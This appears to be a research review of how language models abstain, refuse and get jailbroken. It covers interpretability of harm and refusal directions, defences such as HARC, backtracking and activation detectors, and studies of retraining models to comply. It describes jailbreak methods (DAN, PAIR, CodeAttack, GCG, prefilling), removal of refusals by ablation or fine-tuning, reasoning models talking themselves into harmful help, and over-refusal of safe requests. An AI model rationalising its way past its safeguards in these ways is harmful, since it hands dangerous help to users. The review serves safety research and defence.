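*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces part of the mechanism behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's decisions to answer or decline. It breaks the model's activations into features, each of which responds to a particular concept. According to Itai and colleagues' summary of the finding, the circuit that produces "I don't know" is on by default, and features that respond to familiar entities switch it off.

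When the model was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for a known name suppressed its default of declining to answer, and it answered. Nothing suppressed the default when the question was about Michael Batkin, an invented person, and the model abstained. When the researchers switched on the known-name features during the Batkin question, the model replied that he played chess. Other interventions made the model abstain.

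The same mechanism can fail without any interference, because the model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues think the familiar name suppressed the default refusal even though the model couldn't recall a suitable paper.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. Some features responded to films, cities, songs and athletes that the model knew, and others to ones it did not. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the chat model decline to answer questions about real entities, and strengthening the "known" ones made it invent facts about entities that didn't exist. The researchers had found these features using the base model, the version before chat training, so chat training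 seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour.

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested a small model without that training. They trained it from scratch on Classical Chinese texts alone, then measured its perplexity, or how poorly it predicted a text, on 92 real and 92 invented historical events. Average perplexity was 2.4 times as high for invented events as for real ones. It was 4.2 times as high for events that attributed an impossible deed to a real person, such as the poet Su Shi presenting the art of flying to the court, so the model had learned more than which names were familiar.

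None of this showed in the model's answers. It used phrases such as "I do not know" in 3.5% of its responses to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of its responses to familiar ones. Officials in the training texts often profess ignorance out of politeness before giving a detailed answer, and the model had learned to do the same. Chen and colleagues tested eight models in three languages. Six rated invented history as less probable than real history, but none expressed the uncertainty. Rating a sentence as improbable is only a rough proxy for knowing that one lacks an answer, so these results are better evidence that models have to be taught to express doubt than that these models had doubts to express.

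A signal that predicts abstention may also reflect only the wording of the abstention. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, that predicts when Qwen3-1.7B is about to abstain. Nearly all of the model's abstentions began with the same phrase about its knowledge cutoff, and the probe was largely detecting that upcoming phrase. The Batkin experiment avoids this problem by changing the model's behavior instead of only predicting it.

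Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, without saying which bill. The model confidently answered 1940. When they added a direction for ambiguous questions to its activations, it noted that there were several bills and asked which one the user meant. Across the whole test, however, steering with such directions also made the model abstain more often on questions it should have answered, as a cautious prompt does.

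### Training models to abstain

Ordinary training can teach a model to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns 0, so a model should always answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks have this flaw, and propose penalising wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance.

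Another approach is to reward accurate confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence $q$ with each answer. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward was

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

If the model's true chance of being right is $p$ and it states a confidence of $q$, its expected reward is $p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$. This is highest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so the model still gains by answering more accurately. Training with this reward improved calibration with no loss of accuracy, including on kinds of question outside the training set, whereas training on correctness alone made calibration worse.

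Other methods directly train models to abstain. Son and colleagues applied one, called CRaFT, to three open models and tested them on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. The last two columns of the table show how their results score under the rules above, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before | 63.1% | 19.8% | 17.2% | 43.3 | 3.8 |
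| Llama-3-8B, after | 51.6% | 8.7% | 39.7% | 42.8 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 45.3% | 30.3% | 24.5% | 15.0 | −45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 43.8% | 11.0% | 45.2% | 32.8 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, before | 68.2% | 19.6% | 12.2% | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, after | 53.3% | 9.2% | 37.5% | 44.0 | 25.6 |

After the training, all three models gave far fewer wrong answers. Qwen lost hardly any right answers, so its new abstentions mostly replaced wrong ones. For Llama and Gemma, the loss of right answers accounted for more than half of the increase in abstention. The training was worthwhile for those two models if wrong answers do serious harm, but not if a wrong answer does only as much harm as a right answer does good. The training also reduced accuracy on grade-school maths problems, from 65.5% to 42.3% for Llama and from 62.6% to 37.5% for Qwen.

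Training models to reason at length before answering seems to have made them worse at abstaining. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested 20 models on questions with false premises, missing information or no known answer. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even in maths and science, where these models are strongest. One likely reason is that the training problems nearly always have an answer, so models are rarely rewarded for noticing when a problem has none.

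That drawback doesn't seem inevitable, at least for factual recall, because Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon achieved their low hallucination rates at a high reasoning setting. Problems that cannot be solved as stated were a harder test for the 11 models in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026). The models' activations distinguished impossible maths and coding problems from solvable ones, but the models tended to answer the impossible ones anyway.

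### Does better abstention improve refusal?

Son and colleagues' experiment is also the most direct test of whether learning to abstain makes a model better at refusing harmful requests. Before and after the abstention training, they measured refusals on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, and on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound unsafe.

| Model | AdvBench, refused | XSTest unsafe, refused | XSTest safe, refused |
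|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 21.4% → 31.4% | 100% → 97% | 26.4% → 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.3% → 24.4% | 99% → 94.5% | 35.3% → 54.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.1% → 70.0% | 78% → 100% | 82.8% → 68.6% |

After abstention training, the models refused 10 to 13 percentage points more of the harmful instructions in AdvBench. On XSTest, however, Llama and Qwen refused slightly fewer unsafe requests and many more safe ones than before, which suggests that they had become more likely to decline in general but no better at recognising harm. Gemma refused more unsafe requests and fewer safe ones, but before training it had, unusually, refused safe requests more often than unsafe ones.

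The AdvBench figures also look suspiciously low. Before training, Llama refused every unsafe request in XSTest but only a fifth of the more blatant ones in AdvBench. In Itai and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, refused every test request built from AdvBench. Son and colleagues may therefore have used an unusual setup or undercounted refusals, which makes a 10-point gain hard to interpret.

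Training Llama on safety alone was no better targeted. In Son and colleagues' experiment, its abstentions on TriviaQA rose from 17.2% to 32.3%, almost entirely on questions it had been answering correctly. Right answers fell by 14.6 percentage points and wrong answers by only 0.6. The order of training also mattered. Llama refused 15.2% of XSTest's safe requests when abstention training came before safety training, and 74.8% when the order was reversed.

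Experiments on activations disagree about how closely refusing harmful requests is linked to declining questions the model cannot answer. In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan removed the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 16%. Abstention went from 82% to 88%, a change that was not statistically significant. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that a model with its safety direction removed still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests it should decline for other reasons, such as missing information.

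Itai and colleagues, however, found that suppressing a model's refusals can also make it abstain less on questions it cannot answer. They asked Qwen3-4B who played Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The model said it didn't recall such a character. When they subtracted the refusal direction, it named an actress who does not exist. They warn that a developer who steers a model to abstain less might also unintentionally weaken its refusals.

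Son and colleagues found refusal and abstention directions that were much more alike (a cosine similarity of at least 0.70) than those found by Itai and colleagues (about 0.19) or Aaliyan (0.05 on average). Differences in the prompts may explain part of this disagreement. From their matched prompts, Son and colleagues kept only harmful and unanswerable ones that all six of their models declined, so their directions may mostly reflect that the model is about to decline, whatever the reason.

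Even a strong link would not necessarily help against jailbreaks. Abstention depends on whether the model lacks an answer, but harmful requests are most dangerous when the model can answer them well. A model that knew its own limits well would be confident about those requests, so its uncertainty would give it no reason to refuse.

No published experiment appears to have improved a model's abstention and then measured how well its refusals resist jailbreaks. Son and colleagues used ordinary requests in their tests and measured the effect on refusal only to choose which models to analyse.

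## Recognising harm during a jailbreak without refusing

Recognising that a request is dangerous should give a model a reason to refuse it, unlike recognising that it doesn't know the answer. Yet some jailbroken models have a strong internal signal of harm while they write the harmful answer. Researchers have tried to strengthen the link between that signal and refusal, or to train models to abandon a harmful answer midway. Both approaches block many known attacks, but it is harder to show that their success depends on the model having already recognised the harm.

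### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Chat software wraps each request in a template, which puts a few fixed tokens between the user's last word and the start of the model's answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used this gap to look for signals of both harmfulness and refusal. They had noticed that a model may stop refusing a harmful request when these tokens are missing, which suggested that refusal sometimes forms only after the model has read the request.

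They recorded activations at the end of the request and at the end of the template, focusing on the model's mistakes. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the request, but those for other answered requests at the end of the template. When it wrongly refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for harmless requests at the first position and those for refused requests at the second. The activations therefore seem to track harm at the end of the request and the model's decision at the end of the template.

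*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also considers the alternative explanation that the later position tracks harm too and the model misclassified these requests as harmless. It would then answer them, and its activations would look like those for harmless requests.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not tell the two apart by counting refusals. Instead, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. The model therefore had to report harm with a word that normally begins a helpful answer.

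In this test, "No" meant that a request was safe and "Certainly" meant that it was harmful. For a request to make a cake, the model replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it. For a request to make a bomb, the model replied "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed this to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction. The refusal direction therefore seems to make the model favour words that usually begin a refusal, whatever they mean in context.

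The causal evidence for this result is reasonable in Qwen2.5-14B but doubtful in Llama-3.1-8B. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that adding a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of Qwen's replies and 23% of Llama's. But in a stricter test, which compared the direction with random ones of the same size, it flipped none of Llama's replies and pushed them slightly towards "safe".

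Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. It checks whether a request's activations are closer to those of harmful requests the model refused or harmless ones it answered, and the system can cut off the response if the harmful ones are closer. They report that in Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that try to persuade the model with reasons to comply, while Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to filter unsafe text, correctly classified 17.8%. Persuasion was one of Latent Guard's best cases, and across jailbreak methods it performed comparably to Llama Guard or better. The harmfulness signal also largely survives retraining that removes refusals.

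### What three jailbreaks do to the signals

Some jailbreaks leave the harm signal intact, and developers then need to reconnect it to refusal. When the signal itself fails, the model needs more or better safety training data. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates alone cannot distinguish these cases. It describes an attempt to do so with a classifier that read activations, but withdraws the result as unreliable.

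Chua and colleagues measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B during three kinds of successful attack:

- DAN, which asks the model to play a character without rules, left the harm signal high and suppressed the refusal signal.
- PAIR, which rewords a request automatically, pushed the harm signal below its level for harmless requests. The refusal signal rose.
- CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, suppressed both signals, so the prompt looked harmless.

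PAIR is a problem for any simple account of the refusal direction, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was active before the answer began. The pattern was less clear in Qwen-2.5-7B, where DAN and PAIR left moderate to high readings on both directions and only CodeAttack made the prompt look harmless.

Chua and colleagues then looked at what happened once the model began to answer. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of harmful answers, harmless answers and refusals, and computed two new directions:

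$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{answer}} \propto \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}}^{\text{answer}} \propto \bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}$$

Under DAN and PAIR, both signals rose to about the level found in other harmful answers, while under CodeAttack they rose moderately. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the harm while writing its answer, but too late to change it.

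The measurements only partly support the first half of that conclusion. The harm direction comes from comparing harmful and harmless text, so a high reading may reflect only the wording, which an outside reader could also see. Chua and colleagues also plotted each kind of attack at the token where its signal peaked, so their figures don't show whether recognition lasted.

Other work suggests that a model's recognition of harm can last through a jailbreak. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested models by prefilling their answers with harmful text of increasing length. Refusal rates fell almost to zero as the text grew, but a classifier that read activations at special marker tokens still detected nearly every case, even after 2,500 tokens of harmful text. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that harmfulness also remained easier to detect in the activations than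 refusal during attacks spread over several messages.

A model that recognises harm during a jailbreak might continue because the recognition came too late for it to stop, or because nobody trained it to stop at that point. Experiments that train models to abandon an answer provide direct evidence about which explanation is right.

### Training both signals to rise together

Chua and colleagues propose HARC, a method that trains a model so that harmful requests activate both directions. In theory, if an attack suppressed only one, the other would still trigger a refusal.

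The procedure starts by computing the directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. It selects two to four layers where harmfulness and refusal are most distinct, and where each direction in the prompt resembles its counterpart in the answer. For each training prompt, it then measures how closely the activations align with the directions:

$$p_{\text{harm}} = \cos(h_{\text{request}}, v_{\text{harm}}), \qquad p_{\text{refusal}} = \cos(h_{\text{template}}, v_{\text{refusal}})$$

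Here $h_{\text{request}}$ and $h_{\text{template}}$ are the activations at the end of the request and the end of the template. On harmful prompts, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{refusal}})$$

with a margin $m$ of 0.5. Each term disappears once its signal reaches the margin. Suppose a harmful prompt has a harm reading of 0.6 and a refusal reading of −0.1. The first term is zero and the second is 0.6, so training pushes up only the refusal signal. On harmless prompts, the loss is $\max(0, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, p_{\text{refusal}})$, which pushes both signals down to zero or below.

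HARC applies the same loss to the first 32 tokens of the answer. Another term, $L_{\text{KL}}$, penalises changes in the words the model predicts when it answers harmless prompts. The last term, $L_{\text{text}}$, trains the model to reproduce written refusals when it sees harmful prompts. The total is

$$L = L_{\text{prompt}} + L_{\text{answer}} + 10\,L_{\text{KL}} + L_{\text{text}}$$

HARC gives the term for preserving ordinary behaviour ten times the weight of the other terms. The directions become less accurate as training changes the model, so every 200 steps HARC computes new ones and blends them with the old ones, using 30% new and 70% old.

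The loss pushes up the refusal signal on any prompt labelled harmful, whether or not the harm signal is high. Despite the name "coupling", no term makes refusal depend on recognising harm, and Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect. After training, the harm and refusal directions were more alike in the targeted layers. That could mean that one signal now drives the other, or only that both respond to the same labels.

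### What HARC achieved

The average attack score fell from 0.430 to 0.092 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 on Qwen-2.5-7B, with little change in general ability. Most of the gain came from attacks that use ordinary language. On Llama, the score for persuasion attacks fell from 0.655 to 0.010, while the score for CodeAttack fell only from 0.350 to 0.290.

Chua and colleagues call these scores attack success rates, but they measure average compliance rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. A judge model rated each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.1 could mean that one answer in ten complied fully, or that four in ten gave vague information rated 2, with the rest being refusals in both cases.

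The published scores for the two smaller models also have an odd pattern. With 100 prompts per attack, the rescaled average moves in steps of 0.0025, and many scores for the original models and rival methods fall between whole hundredths, but every score for HARC and its variants is a whole number of hundredths. Chua and colleagues may have rounded the HARC scores. If they instead counted successful attacks for HARC and averaged ratings for the original models, the factors of 4.67 and 4.75 compare two different measures. The results for larger models don't have this pattern, and their averages also fell substantially, from 0.618 to 0.064 on Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 on Qwen-2.5-72B.

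HARC's clearest advantage over rival methods is that models using it rarely refuse harmless requests. It cut refusals of XSTest's safe requests from 10.9% to 3.5% for the smaller Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% for the smaller Qwen. RepBend, a method that changes activations more broadly, had even lower attack scores, but it made Llama refuse 88% of these requests and Qwen refuse all of them. HARC's advantage shrank in larger models, where it raised refusals on CoCoNot, another test of unnecessary refusals, from 2.0% to 7.4% for the 70B Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% for the 72B Qwen.

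### How much comes from coupling?

HARC includes ordinary refusal training, which would block some attacks even without coupling. Chua and colleagues separated the effects by adding one part of the loss at a time. The attack scores below are averages over PAIR, persuasion and CodeAttack, and the refusal columns show the share of XSTest's safe requests that the model refused.

| Training | Llama, attack score | Llama, safe refused | Qwen, attack score | Qwen, safe refused |
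|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Refusal text only | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| Refusal text and preservation | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| The same, with prompt coupling | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| The same, with answer coupling | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
| The same, with both | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

On Llama, refusal training with the preservation term lowered the attack score by 0.259, and adding both kinds of coupling lowered it by another 0.113, or about 30% of the total fall. On Qwen, coupling accounted for about half of the fall. These shares depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts, and no test used coupling without refusal training. Still, coupling improves on ordinary refusal training because it lowers attack scores without making the model refuse more harmless requests.

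Coupling at both positions was no more robust than coupling at one. On Llama, the full method refused about one fewer safe request than prompt coupling alone. On Qwen, it refused about seven or eight fewer, but prompt coupling alone had the better attack score.

The CodeAttack results also fit poorly with the theory of late recognition. CodeAttack hides harm in the prompt and reveals some of it during the answer, so coupling in the answer should help most. On Llama it did, scoring 0.220 against 0.270 for prompt coupling (lower is better). On Qwen, prompt coupling did better, at 0.270 against 0.330, even though the attack had supposedly left it no signal to use.

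After training with HARC, CodeAttack prompts still looked harmless in the models' activations. This may be because the training set contained none of these prompts, and they looked too little like the harmful prompts it did contain. Chua and colleagues instead say that the loss barely acts on activations at right angles to both directions. That explanation is less likely, because the slope of a cosine is steepest at right angles, so the loss should push such activations hardest.

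Chua and colleagues found that retraining the model on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo HARC's protection. They did not test attacks designed with knowledge of HARC.

### Abandoning an answer midway

If a model recognises harm only after it has begun to answer, it needs a way to stop. Models that a researcher steers off course sometimes recover by themselves, but training can make recovery much more dependable. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, taught models to produce a reset token. When it appears, software shows the user only the text that follows it, but the earlier text stays in the model's context while it writes the replacement.

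Training had two stages. In the first, the model saw a harmful request and the beginning of an unsafe answer, and learned to reset and reply safely. In the second, it learned to prefer answers that recovered in this way to fully unsafe ones, and uninterrupted safe answers to ones that reset and turned unsafe. Llama-3-8B reset in 0.2% of the safety tests after the first stage and 49.9% after the second. The second stage reduced its rate of unsafe answers from 4.8% to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data but not taught to reset.

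The method also helped against attacks that were not part of the training. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B, without | Llama-3-8B, with | Gemma-2-2B, without | Gemma-2-2B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled agreement | 85.0% | 2.6% | 50.4% | 11.6% |
| GCG, a machine-generated suffix | 62.5% | 16.5% | 77.0% | 32.0% |
| AutoDAN, long automatically written prompts | 84.0% | 37.0% | 82.0% | 60.0% |
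| Adaptive attack | 73.0% | 21.0% | 82.0% | 27.5% |

The prefill result is strong evidence that a model can change course after it has begun an answer. Llama reset in 98.9% of those tests. It could learn to stop, but ordinary training had not taught it to.

The adaptive attack searched for text that would produce a harmful answer and also prevent a reset at every token. It failed about three quarters of the time, but it was less effective than AutoDAN, which doesn't target backtracking, and on Gemma it was even less effective than ordinary GCG. This result is therefore weak evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve. Repeated attempts also helped attackers. When Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each harmful request, Llama with backtracking gave at least one unsafe answer to 16% of requests, compared with 66% without it. They conclude that all their models remained far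 from adequately robust.

With backtracking, Llama reset in about half of the tests, although the comparison model gave unsafe answers in only about one in twenty. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that many resets threw away acceptable text. But the models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

Deleting a whole answer is wasteful if only one sentence is harmful. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) introduced a method that lets a model go back to any earlier point in its answer and replace only the harmful passage. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) simplified this in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*. Their models output the type of violation and the number of tokens to remove, then continue writing.

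Sel and colleagues first gave the models examples made by inserting harmful passages into good answers. The models then wrote their own answers, and a critic (a separate language model) judged them. The rewards were:

- +1 for a safe answer with no backtracking, or for removing harmful text and continuing well
- −0.2 for removing harmful text but continuing badly
- −0.5 for removing text that was harmless
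- −1 for leaving harmful text in the answer

A model gets as much credit for writing something harmful and then correcting it as for never writing it. That makes sense when software hides the deleted text from users, but someone running an open model could read it before it is removed.

On harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of real conversations, training a model to backtrack reduced unsafe answers from 24% to 1%. Training with the same rewards but no backtracking left the rate at 22%. When Sel and colleagues prevented the model trained to backtrack from doing so, its rate rose to 18%, so most of the improvement came from removing harmful text and relatively little from safer first drafts. When they prevented backtracking only in the middle of an answer, the rate was 7%. The 18% and 7% figures may slightly overstate the value of backtracking, because a model trained to rely on it could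 do worse without it than a model that never learned it.

GCG attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on AdvBench and 4.3% on another set of harmful requests, down from 65.6% and 36.5%. The rates were identical under Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attack. These results are better than the earlier method's, but Sel and colleagues started from different models, so the numbers are not directly comparable. The adaptive attack may also be weak, since it gained nothing over the ordinary version. It was designed to suppress a single reset token, whereas the newer models have many possible backtracking commands.

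*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes making training more adversarial by finding the partial answer from which the model is most likely to continue harmfully, then teaching the model to return to refusal from there. This might prepare a model for attacks that don't resemble random unsafe beginnings.

### Does the model "know"?

Backtracking shows that a model can learn to act on harm in its own answer, but not that the model was already aware of the harm. In both experiments, an outside classifier or critic identified unsafe text during training, and the model may have learned to detect it from those labels. Neither group checked whether resets depend on the harmfulness direction. Erasing that direction from a backtracking model and counting its resets would be a direct test.

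A signal can also be readable without affecting the behaviour in question. Chua and colleagues say that the model knows what it is producing but doesn't turn that knowledge into refusal. Their measurements show that researchers can read harm from the activations, but not whether the model used that information for anything.

Reblitz-Richardson tested which activation patterns refusal depends on in OLMo-3-7B, an open model. For pairs of matched requests that led to opposite moral judgements, the experiment copied part of the model's activations from one request into the other and measured how far the refusal and judgement signals moved. If copying a pattern moves the refusal signal, refusal depends on that pattern to some extent.

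Copying a single harm direction produced 33% of the effect on refusal that came from copying everything. Reblitz-Richardson then copied larger and larger sets of directions related to moral content in general:

| Directions copied | Share of full effect on judgement | Share of full effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

OLMo's judgement drew on more and more of the moral directions, while refusal stopped benefiting after three. Refusal therefore seems to depend partly on a narrow signal of harm and to make little use of the other information the model uses to tell right from wrong. About three quarters of what moved the refusal signal lay outside the moral directions.

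The contrast between the two columns is only suggestive. The experiment used 42 pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the related overall difference ran from −0.07 to 0.39. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test, so the experiment measured changes in a refusal signal that rarely led to an actual refusal.

Other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying the moral directions produced 85% of the full effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so its refusals drew on much broader moral content. Removing Llama's refusal direction also reduced the accuracy of its moral judgements from 75% to 60%, whereas OLMo's barely changed. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between.

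A single harm direction had 33% of the full effect on refusal in OLMo, 38% in Qwen and 59% in Llama, so it is fair to say that all three models use a harm signal when they decide whether to refuse ordinary requests. But none of these requests was a jailbreak. If the harm signal stays high under DAN and the model still complies, something must block or outweigh the signal's usual effect, and nobody has yet shown what.

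### Reading the signal from outside

A developer can use a harm signal that the model doesn't act on, by having an outside detector read the activations and stop the answer. Latent Guard and the classifier in *Any-Depth Alignment* both work this way. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports refusal rates near 100% with 500 tokens of harmful text already in the model's turn, by which point the models' own refusals had largely disappeared. It also reports almost no refusals on harmless tests.

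Detectors can also work in models that have lost the ability to refuse. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) tested one on a version of Llama-3.1-8B modified to remove its refusals. They trained classifiers to recognise jailbreaks from the activations at each layer, then, while the model ran, skipped the layers with the strongest signs of an attack. This blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. They caution that a layer where jailbreaks are easy to detect does not necessarily cause them.

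Because jailbreaks are rare, most of the requests the system disrupted would be harmless. If 1 request in 100 were a jailbreak, the system would disrupt more than seven harmless requests for every jailbreak it stopped. More false alarms could be acceptable if the detector triggered a second check instead of changing the answer immediately.

A detector that reads only the prompt would probably still miss attacks like CodeAttack. Reading activations while the model answers would help, because the harm signal partly returns then, but a filter could also read the harmful text at that point. Activations are more useful when they reveal something a text filter misses, and Latent Guard's result on persuasion suggests they sometimes do. Neither kind of detector protects an open model from someone who runs it privately and switches the detector off.

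## Models retrained to comply that still judge requests harmful

A jailbreak changes the prompt, but someone who has downloaded an open model can also alter its weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it complies without a jailbreak. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj did this to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B using reinforcement learning, imitation of harmful answers, and erasing the refusal direction. All the altered models scored close to 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful, yet some of them still judged that a safe assistant should refuse the requests they were answering.

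### Rating a request instead of answering it

Kabir and Tiganj showed each model harmful requests and asked it to rate how far each request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. They took each rating from the probabilities the model gave to the possible labels, so badly formatted replies could not distort the result.

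After reinforcement learning, both models rated requests about as harmful as the original models did. After imitation training, both models' ratings fell sharply. Erasing the refusal direction lowered Qwen's ratings somewhat and left Llama's near the top of the scale. A model can therefore report accurately that a request is harmful and comply with it anyway.

The ratings covered only harmful requests, so a model that called everything a violation would have done just as well. The collapse after imitation training may also reflect more general damage. That training cut Llama's score on grade-school maths problems from 76.9% to 2.4%, and a model that impaired might fail at any rating task. Qwen kept most of its maths ability, but its instruction-following score fell from 68.9% to 24.9%. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that they did not fully match the settings for the two kinds of training, which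 may explain some of the difference.

Imitation training can also leave the information about harm in place. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on harmful answers, after which attacks on a set of harmful coding requests succeeded 97 to 98% of the time. Given one harmful and one harmless request, simple classifiers reading the models' activations would still rank the harmful one higher more than 97% of the time. Tian and colleagues trained a new classifier for each altered model, so the result shows that the information was present, but not that the original safety mechanism had survived.

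One of these models often began to refuse and then wrote the harmful content anyway. On 32 requests, it was more than 90% likely to open with a refusal, yet it complied with 22 of them. Tian and colleagues' defence, for companies that let customers retrain their models, therefore protects the whole refusal rather than just its first word. It lowered attack success by an average of 72 percentage points compared with undefended retraining, while the models refused only 2.7% of XSTest's safe requests. The defence acts on the response and does not directly strengthen recognition of harm.

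### Reflecting on safety first

If a model still judges requests correctly, telling it to use that judgement might restore its refusals. Kabir and Tiganj added an instruction to consider whether the request was unsafe, whether a safe assistant should refuse it, and whether answering would enable harm. The model did not have to write out this reasoning. The table shows the average harm scores without and with the instruction.

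| Model | After reinforcement learning | After imitation training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 → 1.0 | 4.8 → 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0 → 2.7 | 4.9 → 2.5 |

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that reflection works after reinforcement learning because the model is still aware of the harm, and fails after imitation training because that awareness is gone. This is true of Qwen, where reflection lowered the scores by 4.0 in the reinforcement-learning version and 0.7 in the imitation-trained version. In Llama it lowered them by about the same amount in both versions (2.3 and 2.4), although only the imitation-trained one had lost its explicit judgement.

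The imitation-trained Llama's score may have fallen because the model was damaged and wrote useless answers, rather than because it refused. On another set of harmful requests, 67% of its compliant answers proved genuinely harmful, compared with 82% after reinforcement learning. However, a different test supports the researchers' contrast in both model families. Restoring the original refusal direction partly repaired the models altered by reinforcement learning but had essentially no effect on the imitation-trained ones.

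It is also unclear how much the instruction draws on the model's judgement. It strongly hints that the model should refuse, so a model could follow the hint without assessing the request. Testing it on harmless requests would help settle this, but Kabir and Tiganj used only harmful ones. The instruction is a useful defence only where the developer controls the prompt.

### Arguing from recognition to compliance

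Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which lets them reflect without being told to but can also lead them to argue themselves out of refusing. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, describe a model that was asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. Although nothing in the request suggested it, the model reasoned that the user could be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and helped.

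Yong and Bach tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Developers had trained them on subjects such as maths, science and code, not on harmful answers. On the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT test, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time and the reasoning versions 60 to 95% of the time. These figures count an answer as harmful even if it gives just one useful detail or some vague guidance. Self-jailbreaking, meaning the chain of thought contained at least one such rationalisation, occurred in 20 to 60% of the harmful answers.

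In more than 85% of these cases, the model had correctly reasoned that the request was harmful or illegal. That figure is partly a result of the judge's instructions, which told it to look for rationalisations by a model that clearly understood the harm. When asked directly, the reasoning models labelled 95 to 99% of the requests unsafe, but again there were no harmless requests for comparison.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, independently found the same pattern using 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model had identified the risk before answering, and for DeepSeek-R1 the share was 93.7%.

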